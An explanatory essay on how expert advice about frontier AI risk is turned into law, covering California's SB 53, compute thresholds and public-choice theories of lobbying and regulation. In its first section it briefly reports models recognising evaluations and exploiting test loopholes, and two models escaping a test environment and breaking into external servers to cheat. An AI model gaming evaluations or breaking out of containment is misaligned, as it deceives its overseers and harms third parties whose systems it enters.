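# How expert policy advice on AI and frontier risk gets enacted in democratic politics

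## What experts ask for on frontier AI, and the steps by which advice becomes law

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can write software, answer advanced science questions and work through long tasks with little supervision. Only a few companies can afford to build them. Scientists, company staff, academics and campaigners advise governments to regulate these models, mainly because they fear accidents or misuse on a scale that ordinary product law does not cover. Legislators have adopted part of this advice, and rewrote much of it before passing it into law.

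SB 53, a California law of September 2025, defines the harm that most of the advice aims to prevent. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) describes a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes job losses and biased hiring decisions, regardless of how many people they harm.

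### The recommended measures

The mildest recommendation is that developers publish a safety plan, which states what dangerous abilities they look for in a model and what they will do if they find one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science commissioned by governments, counts 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025, so a law requiring them would mostly make an existing practice mandatory. Developers test for dangerous abilities by trying to get the model to use them before it is released. The report warns that these tests have become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

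In an independent audit, an outsider checks whether the developer followed its plan. Incident reporting rules require developers to tell the state when something goes wrong. SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Whistleblower protection bars a company from punishing employees who disclose a danger.

Licensing goes further by requiring a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a system of this type, in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, prefers a registry, which is a lighter requirement. Developers would tell the government in confidence how they built a model and what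 they know of its risks, without having to pass any test, and commercial buyers would have to check that the model is registered. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could halt the model's use by suspending its registration. Finally, liability makes a developer pay for harm its model causes, which gives the company a financial reason to take precautions but lets it choose which ones.

Companies need to know in advance whether such a law covers them, and they can't tell from the phrase "most capable". Legislators therefore tend to set a threshold for training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. California's SB 53 sets it at 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, about 10,000 of these chips would need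 a year to reach California's threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25, above which a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk".

A compute threshold is practical because a company can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure, and because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small firms. More compute also tends to produce more capable models, but this link is the method's weak point. A small specialised model may still be dangerous, a huge one may be harmless, and better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute over time. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only as a first filter to pick out the models regulators should examine, and would base the developer's further obligations on closer tests. *Risk thresholds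 for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that compute should not determine whether a risk is acceptable. No known model had crossed 10^26 when *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* appeared in February 2025. But training compute is growing about fourfold a year, on Heim and Koessler's figures, so a fixed number soon catches more companies than its drafters intended.

### Who gives the advice, and where they disagree

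The International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, recommends no policies. It describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench useless rules, and one that waits may leave the public exposed. Panels that a government commissions do make recommendations. The best-known is the working group that California's governor convened after he vetoed an earlier bill, and SB 53 partly follows its report. Academics, advocacy groups and AI companies' staff also publish proposals. The staff know the most about the models, and Hadfield points out that governments largely know only what the companies have chosen to disclose.

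Some of these sources share contributors, so they are less independent than their number suggests. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer wrote for both the International AI Safety Report and the California panel. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the panel's three leaders, had proposed the registry for frontier models with Hadfield in 2023. When two expert bodies agree, it helps to check whether the same people sat on both.

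The field's most honoured scientists disagree sharply about the size of the risk. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on machine learning. In Hadfield's summary, Bengio and Hinton are very sure that AI threatens humanity's existence and that governments should act immediately, while LeCun is very sure that the fear is ridiculous and that regulation will stifle innovation. The team that Bengio leads writes more cautiously that some harms are already well documented, others remain uncertain, and progress before 2030 could stall or accelerate dramatically. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), OpenAI has since confirmed, in July 2026, that two of its models left a test's isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to cheat on the test. The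 incident was far from a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it, but it makes loss of control hard to dismiss as pure speculation.

People who agree that the risk is serious still want very different laws. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, argues that the danger depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists what he wants from legislators:

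- risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with a government power to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to the companies
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to develop its successor
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further

On the last of these, La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that regulators could block a model without adequate safeguards from being trained, as well as from being released. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate".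 Because experts disagree, a legislator who wants to follow their advice still has to choose which experts to follow.

### From recommendation to enforcement

Suppose a panel of scientists recommends that every developer of a frontier model hire an independent auditor each year and publish the findings. In an American-style legislature, the idea needs a sponsor, a member willing to introduce it as a bill. The sponsor, the legislature's lawyers and often a few friendly campaign groups turn it into legal text. Before anyone votes, they settle much of the eventual law, including details the scientists left open: which companies count as developers, from whom the auditor must be independent, and how much a company is fined if it refuses.

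The bill then goes to one or more committees. A chair can often kill it by never scheduling a hearing. Members can demand changes in return for their support, and companies and campaigners testify and propose wording. A member worried about start-ups may amend the bill to exempt developers below a certain revenue, while one who listens to the large companies may delay the audits for several years or only require developers to describe any audits they commission. Late in SB 53's passage, legislators removed an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

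The whole chamber votes on the floor, where members may offer further amendments. A second chamber usually repeats the process, and if it changes the text, the first must agree to the new version. California's Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate voted 29 to 8 in September for a text the Assembly had since amended. The governor (or, for a federal bill, the president) then signs or vetoes the bill. Legislators can override a veto, normally with two-thirds of each chamber, but seldom do. Even the possibility of a veto affects bills, because sponsors trim their text to avoid one. SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature, according to the dates in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

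The audit rule can still change after that. The legislature may amend the act the following year, sometimes under a bargain with the governor who signed it, and Congress may override a state law (preemption). An agency writes the detailed rules, such as who qualifies as an auditor and what an auditor must examine, and companies and campaigners comment on the drafts. The legislature sets the agency's budget, which limits how many staff it can hire. When a company breaks the rules, an attorney general chooses whether to sue and a judge decides what "independent" means.

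That makes eight steps, counting later amendment separately. If the audit rule had an 80 per cent chance of passing each step unchanged (a figure invented for illustration), it would pass all eight unchanged about one time in six, since 0.8^8 ≈ 0.17. In practice the steps are not independent, because people at the earlier steps anticipate what people at the later ones will do. Experts do this too, so some of the change happens before the advice reaches a legislator. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on modest measures such as transparency laws because these "felt like all that was possible".

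In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, ministers draft most bills and usually have a majority in the lower house, so most of the bargaining over an audit rule would happen inside the government before any bill appeared. No separately elected president or governor can veto the bill, and amendments rarely succeed unless ministers accept them.

### Fidelity and distortion

Fidelity is how closely an enacted law matches the expert advice behind it. It has three parts: scope (whom the law covers), duty (what it requires of them) and enforcement (what happens if they do not comply). A law can match the advice more closely on some parts than on others. SB 53's main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a safety plan and follow it. Only the Attorney General can sue them, for at most $1 million per violation.

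Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticized the law's enforcement provisions. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that compliance will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. This criticism is mostly right. The law also requires developers to report critical incidents and send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, but developers write those reports themselves and the law appoints no auditor to verify them.

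A law can depart from expert advice without being worse for it. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in the main training run, since later fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent and developers repeat it many times. California's legislators counted the later training as well. By 2026 Bengio and colleagues were reporting that gains in ability come increasingly from what developers do after the initial run, so the legislators' choice now looks better.

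More often, legislators depart from expert advice on questions where experts have no special authority. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is a question of fact, and a legislator who ignores good evidence on it makes bad law. But how much cost and delay society should accept to reduce that danger depends on values, and there a virologist's vote should count no more than a shopkeeper's. SB 53's revenue limit involves both kinds of question. Legislators acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation, but they exempted those companies from the main duties to avoid burdening them. Someone who thinks this was a poor trade can still consider it legitimate, because the legislators stated both the risk and their reason for accepting it in public, where voters could hold them to account.

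A change is a distortion when it rests on a factual error or serves interests that voters would not knowingly have favoured. The latter can happen because an industry has captured its regulators or because most voters have good reason not to study the subject. It can be hard to tell from a statute whether a change is a distortion. For example, late amendments raised the same revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million, and the Assembly committee describes them as a response to opponents' concerns. The wording would be identical whether the change was a considered concession to smaller firms or a favour to a company with $400 million in revenue.

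According to Infobae, the academic panel AI100, which Stanford University convenes, wrote in November 2026 that billions of people feel AI's effects but have had almost no say in its development, and asked for AI's course to become a collective decision.

Experts can blur the line between facts and values. *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Roger Pielke's online series about his book *The Honest Broker*, distinguishes the issue advocate from the honest broker. The advocate tries to narrow the available choices, often to one, while the broker clarifies the choices or adds to them. Pielke compares the broker to a travel website, which shows customers where they could go and lets them decide. He also describes a science arbiter, who answers decision-makers' factual questions, and a pure scientist, who stays out of politics. A reviewer in American Scientist traces the scheme partly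 to two views of democracy. In the view Pielke names after James Madison, interests compete and experts join in like anyone else. In the view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts set out the options for those who decide.

Pielke regards open advocacy as fundamental to a healthy democracy. He objects to stealth advocacy, in which experts present their own preference as if science dictated it. In the last chapter of his book, Pielke (2007) warned that this habit threatens the honest broker in particular. It also makes any judgement of fidelity unreliable, because a legislature that rejects the experts' preference then appears to have rejected the science.

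In Pielke's terms, Bengio and colleagues are close to science arbiters, and Amodei is an open advocate whose company has a stake in the outcome. An honest broker on frontier AI would compare a transparency law, a licensing system and a ban, setting out the drawbacks of each and the dangers it would leave in place. Pielke thinks individuals rarely manage this, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy, so he would give the work to committees. The more people disagree about what they want, the more a subject needs this work. He contrasts an approaching tornado, where the public mainly needs to know where it is heading, with abortion, where no forecast would end the argument. Frontier AI resembles both. Nobody wants an engineered pandemic, but people disagree about how much growth, openness or competition to give up to make one less likely, and scientists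 have not agreed on how likely it is.

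## Public-choice theory: how votes, lobbying and agencies change expert advice

Pielke's honest broker leaves the final choice to politicians. Public-choice theorists, mostly economists, study how politicians are then likely to choose. They assume that voters, legislators, officials and experts respond to their own incentives, much as buyers and sellers do in a market. People can do this without being corrupt. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) compares politicians to coal miners, who supply other people with coal but work to earn a living. He assumes that political parties likewise seek office for its income, prestige and power, and write policies to win votes, so any good laws voters get are a by-product.

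If that is roughly right, expert advice will change on its way into law even when everyone involved is honest and competent. How it changes depends on whose incentives matter most, and theorists disagree a good deal about that.

### Voters who have little reason to study the advice

Suppose the better party's victory would be worth $10,000 to a voter, and the chance that her vote decides the election is one in ten million (both figures are invented). Voting correctly is then worth a tenth of a cent to her, which is less than the value of a minute spent reading an expert report. Downs concludes that most citizens act reasonably when they learn no more about politics than they happen to hear from friends or on the car radio, which is called rational ignorance. All voters would gain if they all studied the issues, because parties would then have to adopt policies that served them. But each voter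 gets that benefit whether or not she studies them herself, so hardly anyone does. Downs allows for exceptions, such as people who enjoy politics, expect a very close race, or want to sway other voters or lobby the government.

A party therefore wins few votes by adopting a sound recommendation that hardly anyone has heard of, and loses few by dropping it. Ignorance also lets what Downs calls persuaders sway uncertain voters with a biased selection of facts, all of which may be true. Spreading facts costs money, so people with money have more influence than their own votes would give them, and a party that wants to win has to take notice. Downs sees lobbying, and giving in to it, as sensible responses to costly information rather than as corruption. He also observes that people earn their income in one industry but spend it on the products of many, so they have good reason to keep track of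 the laws that govern their own industry and much less reason to keep track of the others.

In *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No* (Cato Unbound, 2013), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman accepts that voters know little but denies that they rationally chose to stay ignorant. He argues that people who had worked out, as Downs supposes, how little one vote matters would be unlikely to vote at all. More probably, he thinks, many voters believe they already know enough. If he is right, a campaign that shows voters what they have missed could change their minds, whereas Downs's voters would still have little reason to pay attention.

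Donald Wittman (1995), in *The Myth of Democratic Failure*, doubts that voters' ignorance does much harm. A voter who has never read a bill can look at who endorses it, and the opposition party has an incentive to tell her about a law that hurts her. Voters' mistakes also tend to cancel out. If 990,000 of a million voters toss a coin and the other 10,000 know which of two policies is better, the coin-tossers split almost evenly and the informed 1 per cent decide the result.

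Caplan (2007), in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, disputes this last step. If the 990,000 favour the worse policy by just 51 to 49, it leads by 19,800 votes, which 10,000 informed voters can't overturn. Caplan claims that real voters do lean the wrong way. Compared with economists, they underrate markets, trade with foreigners and labour-saving change, and they are too gloomy about the economy. His main evidence is a 1996 survey that asked about 1,500 members of the American public and 250 economists the same questions. Much of the gap remained after he adjusted for differences such as income and ideology.

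Like Downs, Caplan starts from the tiny effect of one vote. A voter loses practically nothing by holding a false belief about tariffs, since her vote won't set the tariff. She can therefore keep whichever belief she finds most comfortable. The Independent Institute's review of the book calls this "rational irrationality" and gives the example of people supporting protectionism because it fits a worldview that makes them feel good about themselves.

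Voter ignorance should leave legislators much more room to follow the experts (or the lobbyists) than voter bias does. Where voters hold a firm but mistaken view, more public attention makes the law worse. Caplan's method for identifying such mistakes works only if the experts he uses as a yardstick are right. That is a reasonable assumption for tariffs, where economists largely agree. But a gap between expert and public opinion does not show that voters are wrong if experts disagree among themselves, or if the public wants something different without being mistaken about the facts. Wittman's optimism is harder to justify for rules against rare disasters. Voters can punish a party for results they see before the next election, but these rules may produce no visible results for decades.

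### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of people

Suppose a safety rule is worth $2 to each of 250 million adults and costs five firms $60 million each. The public gains $500 million and the firms lose $300 million, so the rule passes a cost-benefit test by $200 million. But few adults would give up an afternoon to campaign for a rule worth $2 to them. If a firm could pay lobbyists $5 million to cut the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, it would save $6 million on average, for a net gain of $1 million.

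Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. Many social scientists had assumed that they would. If the campaign for the safety rule succeeds, the people who stayed at home get their $2 as well. Olson concluded that a large group will not act unless someone compels its members to contribute or offers them a separate reward. On his account, big lobbying organisations such as trade unions and professional associations keep their members through compulsory membership or useful services, and lobby as a sideline.

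The five firms face a weaker form of the same temptation. If a second $5 million would lower the rule's chances by only 5 more percentage points, it would be worth $15 million to the five firms together but $3 million to each, so no firm would pay for it alone. Olson expected small groups to do some of what would benefit them jointly, but too little. He also expected their biggest members to bear more than their share of the cost.

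Olson's claim about large groups is too strong as a description of how people behave. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom called it the "zero contribution thesis" and cited laboratory experiments that contradict it. In these experiments, people receive money and can put some of it into a common fund that benefits everyone. They typically put in about half at first, although each would earn more by giving nothing. Contributions then fall over repeated rounds, which is closer to what Olson would expect. Political campaigns have to last for years, so this decline may matter more than the high initial contributions.

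Olson thought his theory was not particularly useful for studying religious and philanthropic groups. That is a serious gap, because such groups often carry expert advice to legislators. One rich donor can also pay for a campaign that benefits millions of strangers. Those people still don't organise, but they have a lobbyist, whose priorities may differ from theirs.

### Regulation as something an industry buys

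George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) turned this into a theory of who gets which laws. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers do. A political party needs votes and resources, and an industry can supply both through contributions, campaign staff and its members' votes. In return, the state can use powers that no private firm has to subsidise the industry, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, industries acquire their own regulation and that it operates primarily for their benefit.

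Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since 1938. An industry may even prefer such protection to cash. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Stigler reckoned that refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but new refiners would have entered the industry to claim a share of it.

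Stigler used state limits on truck weights for one of his statistical tests. By the early 1930s every American state had such limits, and railways wanted them strict because trucks were taking their freight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were better, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, on which trucks could hardly compete. For four-wheeled trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. The result only partly supports his theory, because an official acting purely in the public interest would also have kept heavy trucks off bad roads.

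Stigler's test on occupational licensing gave weaker results. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was large and concentrated in cities, and so easier to organise. Over half of his estimates for 11 occupations were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were "not robust". An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of five core weaknesses in Stigler's article, citing in particular the words "as a rule". In *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), a collection of essays on the article, the legal scholar Richard Epstein accepts that interest groups still shape regulation but argues that industry often comes second.

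Later writers called Stigler's idea regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never used the phrase. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars often allege capture without proving it. They argue that anyone alleging capture should state a defensible view of the public interest, show that the rule moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended and worked for that move. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the industry has diluted a rule that still does some good.

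This is a much better standard than looking at who profits. A firm may profit from a rule it never asked for, and a legislator may weaken a bill because she thinks it costs too much. But the test is hard to apply, because firms rarely write down their intentions and people who disagree about the public interest will judge the same law differently. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects large technology companies to shape AI rules in their own favour, but any particular case would still need this kind of proof.

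*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists help legislators pursue goals they already share, rather than buying their votes. If lobbyists were buying votes, they ought to concentrate on undecided legislators, but they spend much of their time with those who already agree with them. The paper explains this by the shortage of time and staff in legislators' offices. A member may care about forty subjects but have the staff to work seriously on only five. A lobbyist who brings her a draft amendment, an analysis and a count of likely votes makes one of the forty much easier to pursue, so she shifts her effort towards it without changing her opinions.

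This kind of help can benefit expert advice as easily as harm it, since a research institute can also give a friendly legislator a finished draft. Industry still has an advantage if it can pay for more drafts. A record of meetings between a company and a legislator can't by itself show whether the company bought a vote or helped an ally, and both may change the text in the same way.

The economist Gary Becker raised a different objection in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983). A wasteful policy takes more from its losers than it gives to its winners, so the losers will fight harder, other things being equal. Becker therefore expected competition to favour policies that do more good than harm, and to favour the less wasteful ways of subsidising any given group. By this reasoning, supporters of the $2 safety rule should have the advantage, since they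 have $500 million at stake against $300 million for the firms. But they can't organise, and in Becker's own model a group's influence depends partly on how well it controls free riding. The oil quotas are also hard to reconcile with his prediction, since consumers paid about twice what the refiners gained, although President Nixon ended the quotas in 1973, when the country was short of oil.

### The politician who balances both sides

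Stigler mostly wrote as if one group outbid the others for favorable regulation and everyone else paid for it. His Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman found this unsatisfactory, and reports that Stigler came to agree. Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) centers on a regulator who wants the largest possible majority. Producers reward the regulator for higher profits, and consumers reward the regulator for lower prices.

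When a regulator has raised the price close to the level that would maximise producers' profits, a further small increase adds almost nothing to profits but still annoys consumers. A regulator who cares at all about consumers' votes will therefore stop short of that level, so even a well-organised industry gets less from the government than it could from a perfect private cartel. By the same reasoning, a regulator who cares at all about producers' support won't push their profits down to the minimum.

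A toy version makes the balance easy to calculate. Let *r* be the strictness of a safety rule and *w* the share of voters who notice it. The politician's support is

support = 8*wr* − *r*²

The first term is support from voters who notice the rule and want it to be strict. The second is opposition from the firms, which quadruples when strictness doubles. Support peaks when one more unit of strictness would gain as much support as it loses, at 8*w* = 2*r*, or *r* = 4*w*.

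| Share of voters who notice | Best strictness for the politician | Support at that strictness |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 16 |
| Three quarters | 3 | 9 |
| One quarter | 1 | 1 |

The danger and the scientific evidence are the same in every row. The firms want a strictness of 0 and the voters want more than the politician ever offers, so neither side gets its ideal. If experts recommend 4 and only a quarter of voters notice, a politician who follows the advice gets support of −8. She would get more support by passing a rule of strictness 1 and calling it a first step.

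More attention moves this rule closer to what voters want, but closer to expert advice only if voters want roughly what the experts recommend. If voters are biased in the way Caplan describes, more attention would move the rule away from the advice under the same formula. The formula also treats attention as fixed, although campaigners and firms both spend money to change it.

Peltzman's full model predicts that regulation will lean towards producers in a depression and towards consumers in a boom, because politicians spread losses and gains over both groups. It also predicts that governments will gain more from regulating industries that are naturally monopolies or naturally very competitive than those in between, where the price is already near the political balance. This might explain why governments regulated both railways and barbers. Peltzman conceded that it does not explain why they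 left many competitive shops and manufacturers unregulated, and he presented several of his predictions as untested hypotheses.

The model's more basic weakness is that it does not predict how far a law will favour each side. Peltzman recognised that, without knowing how strongly each side rewards the politician, nobody can tell whether the result will be an even compromise or almost everything the industry asked for. Nearly any law can be explained afterwards as a compromise, so the theory is useful mainly when something changes, such as public attention or the industry's profits, and a researcher can check whether the law moved in the predicted direction.

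### Bootleggers and Baptists

Sometimes part of an industry supports the same policy as the campaigners. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for federal regulators, described this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). The title refers to laws in the American South that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because legal shops had to close. The two groups didn't need to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, which the bootleggers could not have supplied.

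Yandle thought that rules with both kinds of support were likely to last. In his account, the moral campaigner may care mostly that a rule exists, while the firm that profits cares a great deal about its wording. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) gives a well-known example. Power companies could reduce sulphur pollution cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from the western United States. Coal interests in the East, whose coal contained more sulphur, joined environmentalists in favouring rules that made new power plants install scrubbers, machines that clean the smoke, whichever coal they burned. The rules helped eastern mines keep their customers, but the cost of scrubbers gave power companies a reason to keep older, dirtier plants running.

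In a case like this, lawmakers adopt the experts' aim but not their preferred method, so a reader who checked only whether Congress had acted on air pollution would conclude that it had taken the experts' advice. But a rule isn't necessarily bad because it has a bootlegger behind it. Almost any rule makes some firm richer, and the standard counterexample is the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which also had industrial backers. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic has to show that the profiting firm worked to change the rule and that the public lost by the change.

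### Agencies that want to grow

After a law passes, an agency usually has to carry it out. William Niskanen (1971), a former US Defense Department analyst, argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* that officials try to enlarge their agency's budget because salaries, prestige and influence tend to grow with it. The legislature funds the agency but has no rival agency whose price it can compare, and it knows less than the officials about what the work costs.

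Suppose an agency inspects factories. The first inspection is worth $100,000 to the public, each further one is worth $1,000 less, and every inspection costs $60,000. The legislature would like about 40 inspections, because each one after that costs more than it is worth. The agency offers 80 or none. At 80, the surplus from the early inspections just covers the losses on the later ones, so the legislature is no worse off than with no inspections and accepts. When the value of each further inspection falls by a constant amount, as it does here, Niskanen's agency does twice as much as it should.

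Niskanen's agency does too much of everything, whereas Stigler's captured agency does too little to restrain its industry. If experts recommend occasional audits, Niskanen's agency might turn them into a permanent programme with a large staff and officials who sincerely believe in it.

The assumption that agencies can make an all-or-nothing offer is doubtful, because legislators can hold hearings, order audits of the agency, or grant half the money. Niskanen later revised his view, arguing that officials want more money they can spend as they please, which doesn't necessarily mean a bigger agency. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson found that agency heads often care more about autonomy than size, and turn down new duties that would bring controversy or blame. Such an agency might quietly neglect part of a law it was meant to enforce. Knowing that officials are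 self-interested is therefore not enough to predict enforcement, which also depends on what those officials want and how closely anyone watches them.

### Experts have interests too

If voters, firms and officials respond to incentives, we should expect the people who advise them to do so too. David Levy and Sandra Peart (2017) argue in *Escape from Democracy* that experts are the same kind of people as everyone else. Experts may care about the truth, but they also care about fees, standing and the theories on which they have built their careers. One of Levy and Peart's cases is American economics textbooks during the Cold War. Successive editions suggested that the Soviet economy might overtake the American one, but at a later and later date. The textbook writers did not change their underlying view when the forecast failed.

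Honest but stubborn experts would have left the same record, so it is weaker evidence about motives than about the lack of correction. Levy and Peart's proposed remedies would help whatever the motive. They want experts to disclose their interests and the choices behind their results, and to take society's goals from public discussion instead of choosing their own. The second demand is close to Pielke's objection to stealth advocacy.

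In *Expert Failure*, Roger Koppl (2018) defines an expert as anyone paid to give an opinion. He thinks experts' opinions are most likely to be bad when they decide for other people and have no competitors. Much of his material comes from forensic science. A police laboratory may be the only one to examine a fingerprint, its staff may know which suspect the police favour, and nobody outside checks the result. Koppl proposes sometimes sending the same evidence to several laboratories that don't know each other's answers. Competition can also lead to bad advice, because clients who can choose among experts can pick one whose opinion suits them, as parties to lawsuits do. Koppl's proposal partly avoids this by having more than one expert answer the same question.

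*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a legislator can learn from one adviser who knows the truth when she doesn't and whose interests differ slightly from hers. If the advice is free to give and she can't check it, the adviser will in effect reveal only a range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

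Suppose, for example, that the danger of some technology lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The legislator wants the strictness of her rule to equal the danger. The adviser is more cautious and wants the rule to be 0.05 stricter, and both know about this difference. If the legislator took the adviser's figures at face value, he would report 0.45 when the danger was 0.40. She would learn to subtract 0.05, so he would add more, and exact figures would soon carry no information.

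Broad messages such as "low", "medium" and "high" can still work, because exaggerating from one to the next would move the rule further than the adviser wants. For each message, the legislator picks the middle of the range it covers. An adviser who sees a danger on the border between two ranges must find the two resulting rules equally good. Because he wants a slightly stricter rule than the legislator would choose, this happens only if the upper range is longer than the lower one by four times his bias, a difference of 0.2 here. Three ranges of length *x*, *x* + 0.2 and *x* + 0.4 must add up to 1, so *x* is about 0.13. Four ranges would need 4*x* + 1.2 = 1, which makes *x* negative, so at most three messages can lead to different rules.

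| Message | True danger lies between | Legislator's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 and 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 and 1 | 0.73 |

A bias of one twentieth has reduced an exact measurement to three words. The cautious adviser is vaguest about serious dangers, where the legislator may most need detail, because "high" covers more than half the scale. An industry adviser who wanted the rule weaker by the same amount would produce the reverse pattern and be vaguest about small dangers. Crawford and Sobel found that, in general, the most informative advice available becomes more useful as the two sides' preferences grow closer.

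The legislator could also let the adviser decide. Every rule would then be 0.05 stricter than she wants, but her typical error (the root mean square) is about 0.13 when she decides using his three messages and 0.29 when she has no advice. She therefore does better by delegating the decision than by keeping it and listening to him. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) makes the general version of this argument. It is probably the best case for technocracy that public-choice reasoning offers, but it depends on the bias being small and on the legislator knowing that it is. If the adviser wanted rules 0.3 stricter than she does, she would do better to ignore him and guess than to delegate.

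All this applies to advice that nobody can check. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) contrasts such advice with older models in which advisers can withhold evidence but can't fake it. In those models, a company that has a reassuring test result will publish it, so a sceptical legislator can assume the worst about a company that publishes nothing. Real advice falls between the two cases, since an expert can slant a judgement more easily than a measurement. A legislator therefore learns more from a law that forces companies to publish their raw results than from one that asks for their opinion of the results.

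Consulting more advisers also helps. Attila Ambrus and Shih En Lu showed that when a policymaker consults several experts and the range of possible truths is wide enough, she can in principle learn nearly everything, and do better than by handing the decision to one of them. Each expert's report can be checked against the others. This agrees with Koppl's advice to consult rival experts, but it fails if the experts agree on their answers beforehand. It also works less well when panels share members, as the International AI Safety Report and California's working group did.

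## What the theories forecast for frontier AI law

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a legislator can pass any rule she likes after hearing her adviser, but real legislators may lose that freedom while they are still working out what the right rule is. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes AI policy as a race between policymakers, who need time to learn about the technology, and an industry that gains political power as it grows. Callander makes this argument in a short chapter, without a formal model or data.

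### A race between learning and lobbying

Callander thinks most of AI's harms show up only when people use the technology, so officials learn about them faster if the industry grows. If researchers could discover the harms in a laboratory, he says, governments should hold the industry back until the researchers had done so. Letting the industry grow also gives it political power, and by the time officials know what to require, the companies may be strong enough to stop them. The companies may know more about the harms than officials do, but they hope to profit from AI and have little reason to share bad news.

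To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that each year officials become 20 percentage points more likely to know the right rule but 15 points less likely to enact it over industry opposition.

| Years of waiting | Officials know the right rule | They can still pass it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 85% | 17% |
| 2 | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| 3 | 60% | 55% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 40% | 32% |
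| 5 | 100% | 25% | 25% |

The best time to act is after about three years, when officials still have a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. If the industry's power grew twice as fast, they should act after two years and would succeed only 16 per cent of the time. Callander's warning that delay helps the industry is therefore a better argument for starting with laws that speed up learning, such as incident reporting, than for passing everything at once.

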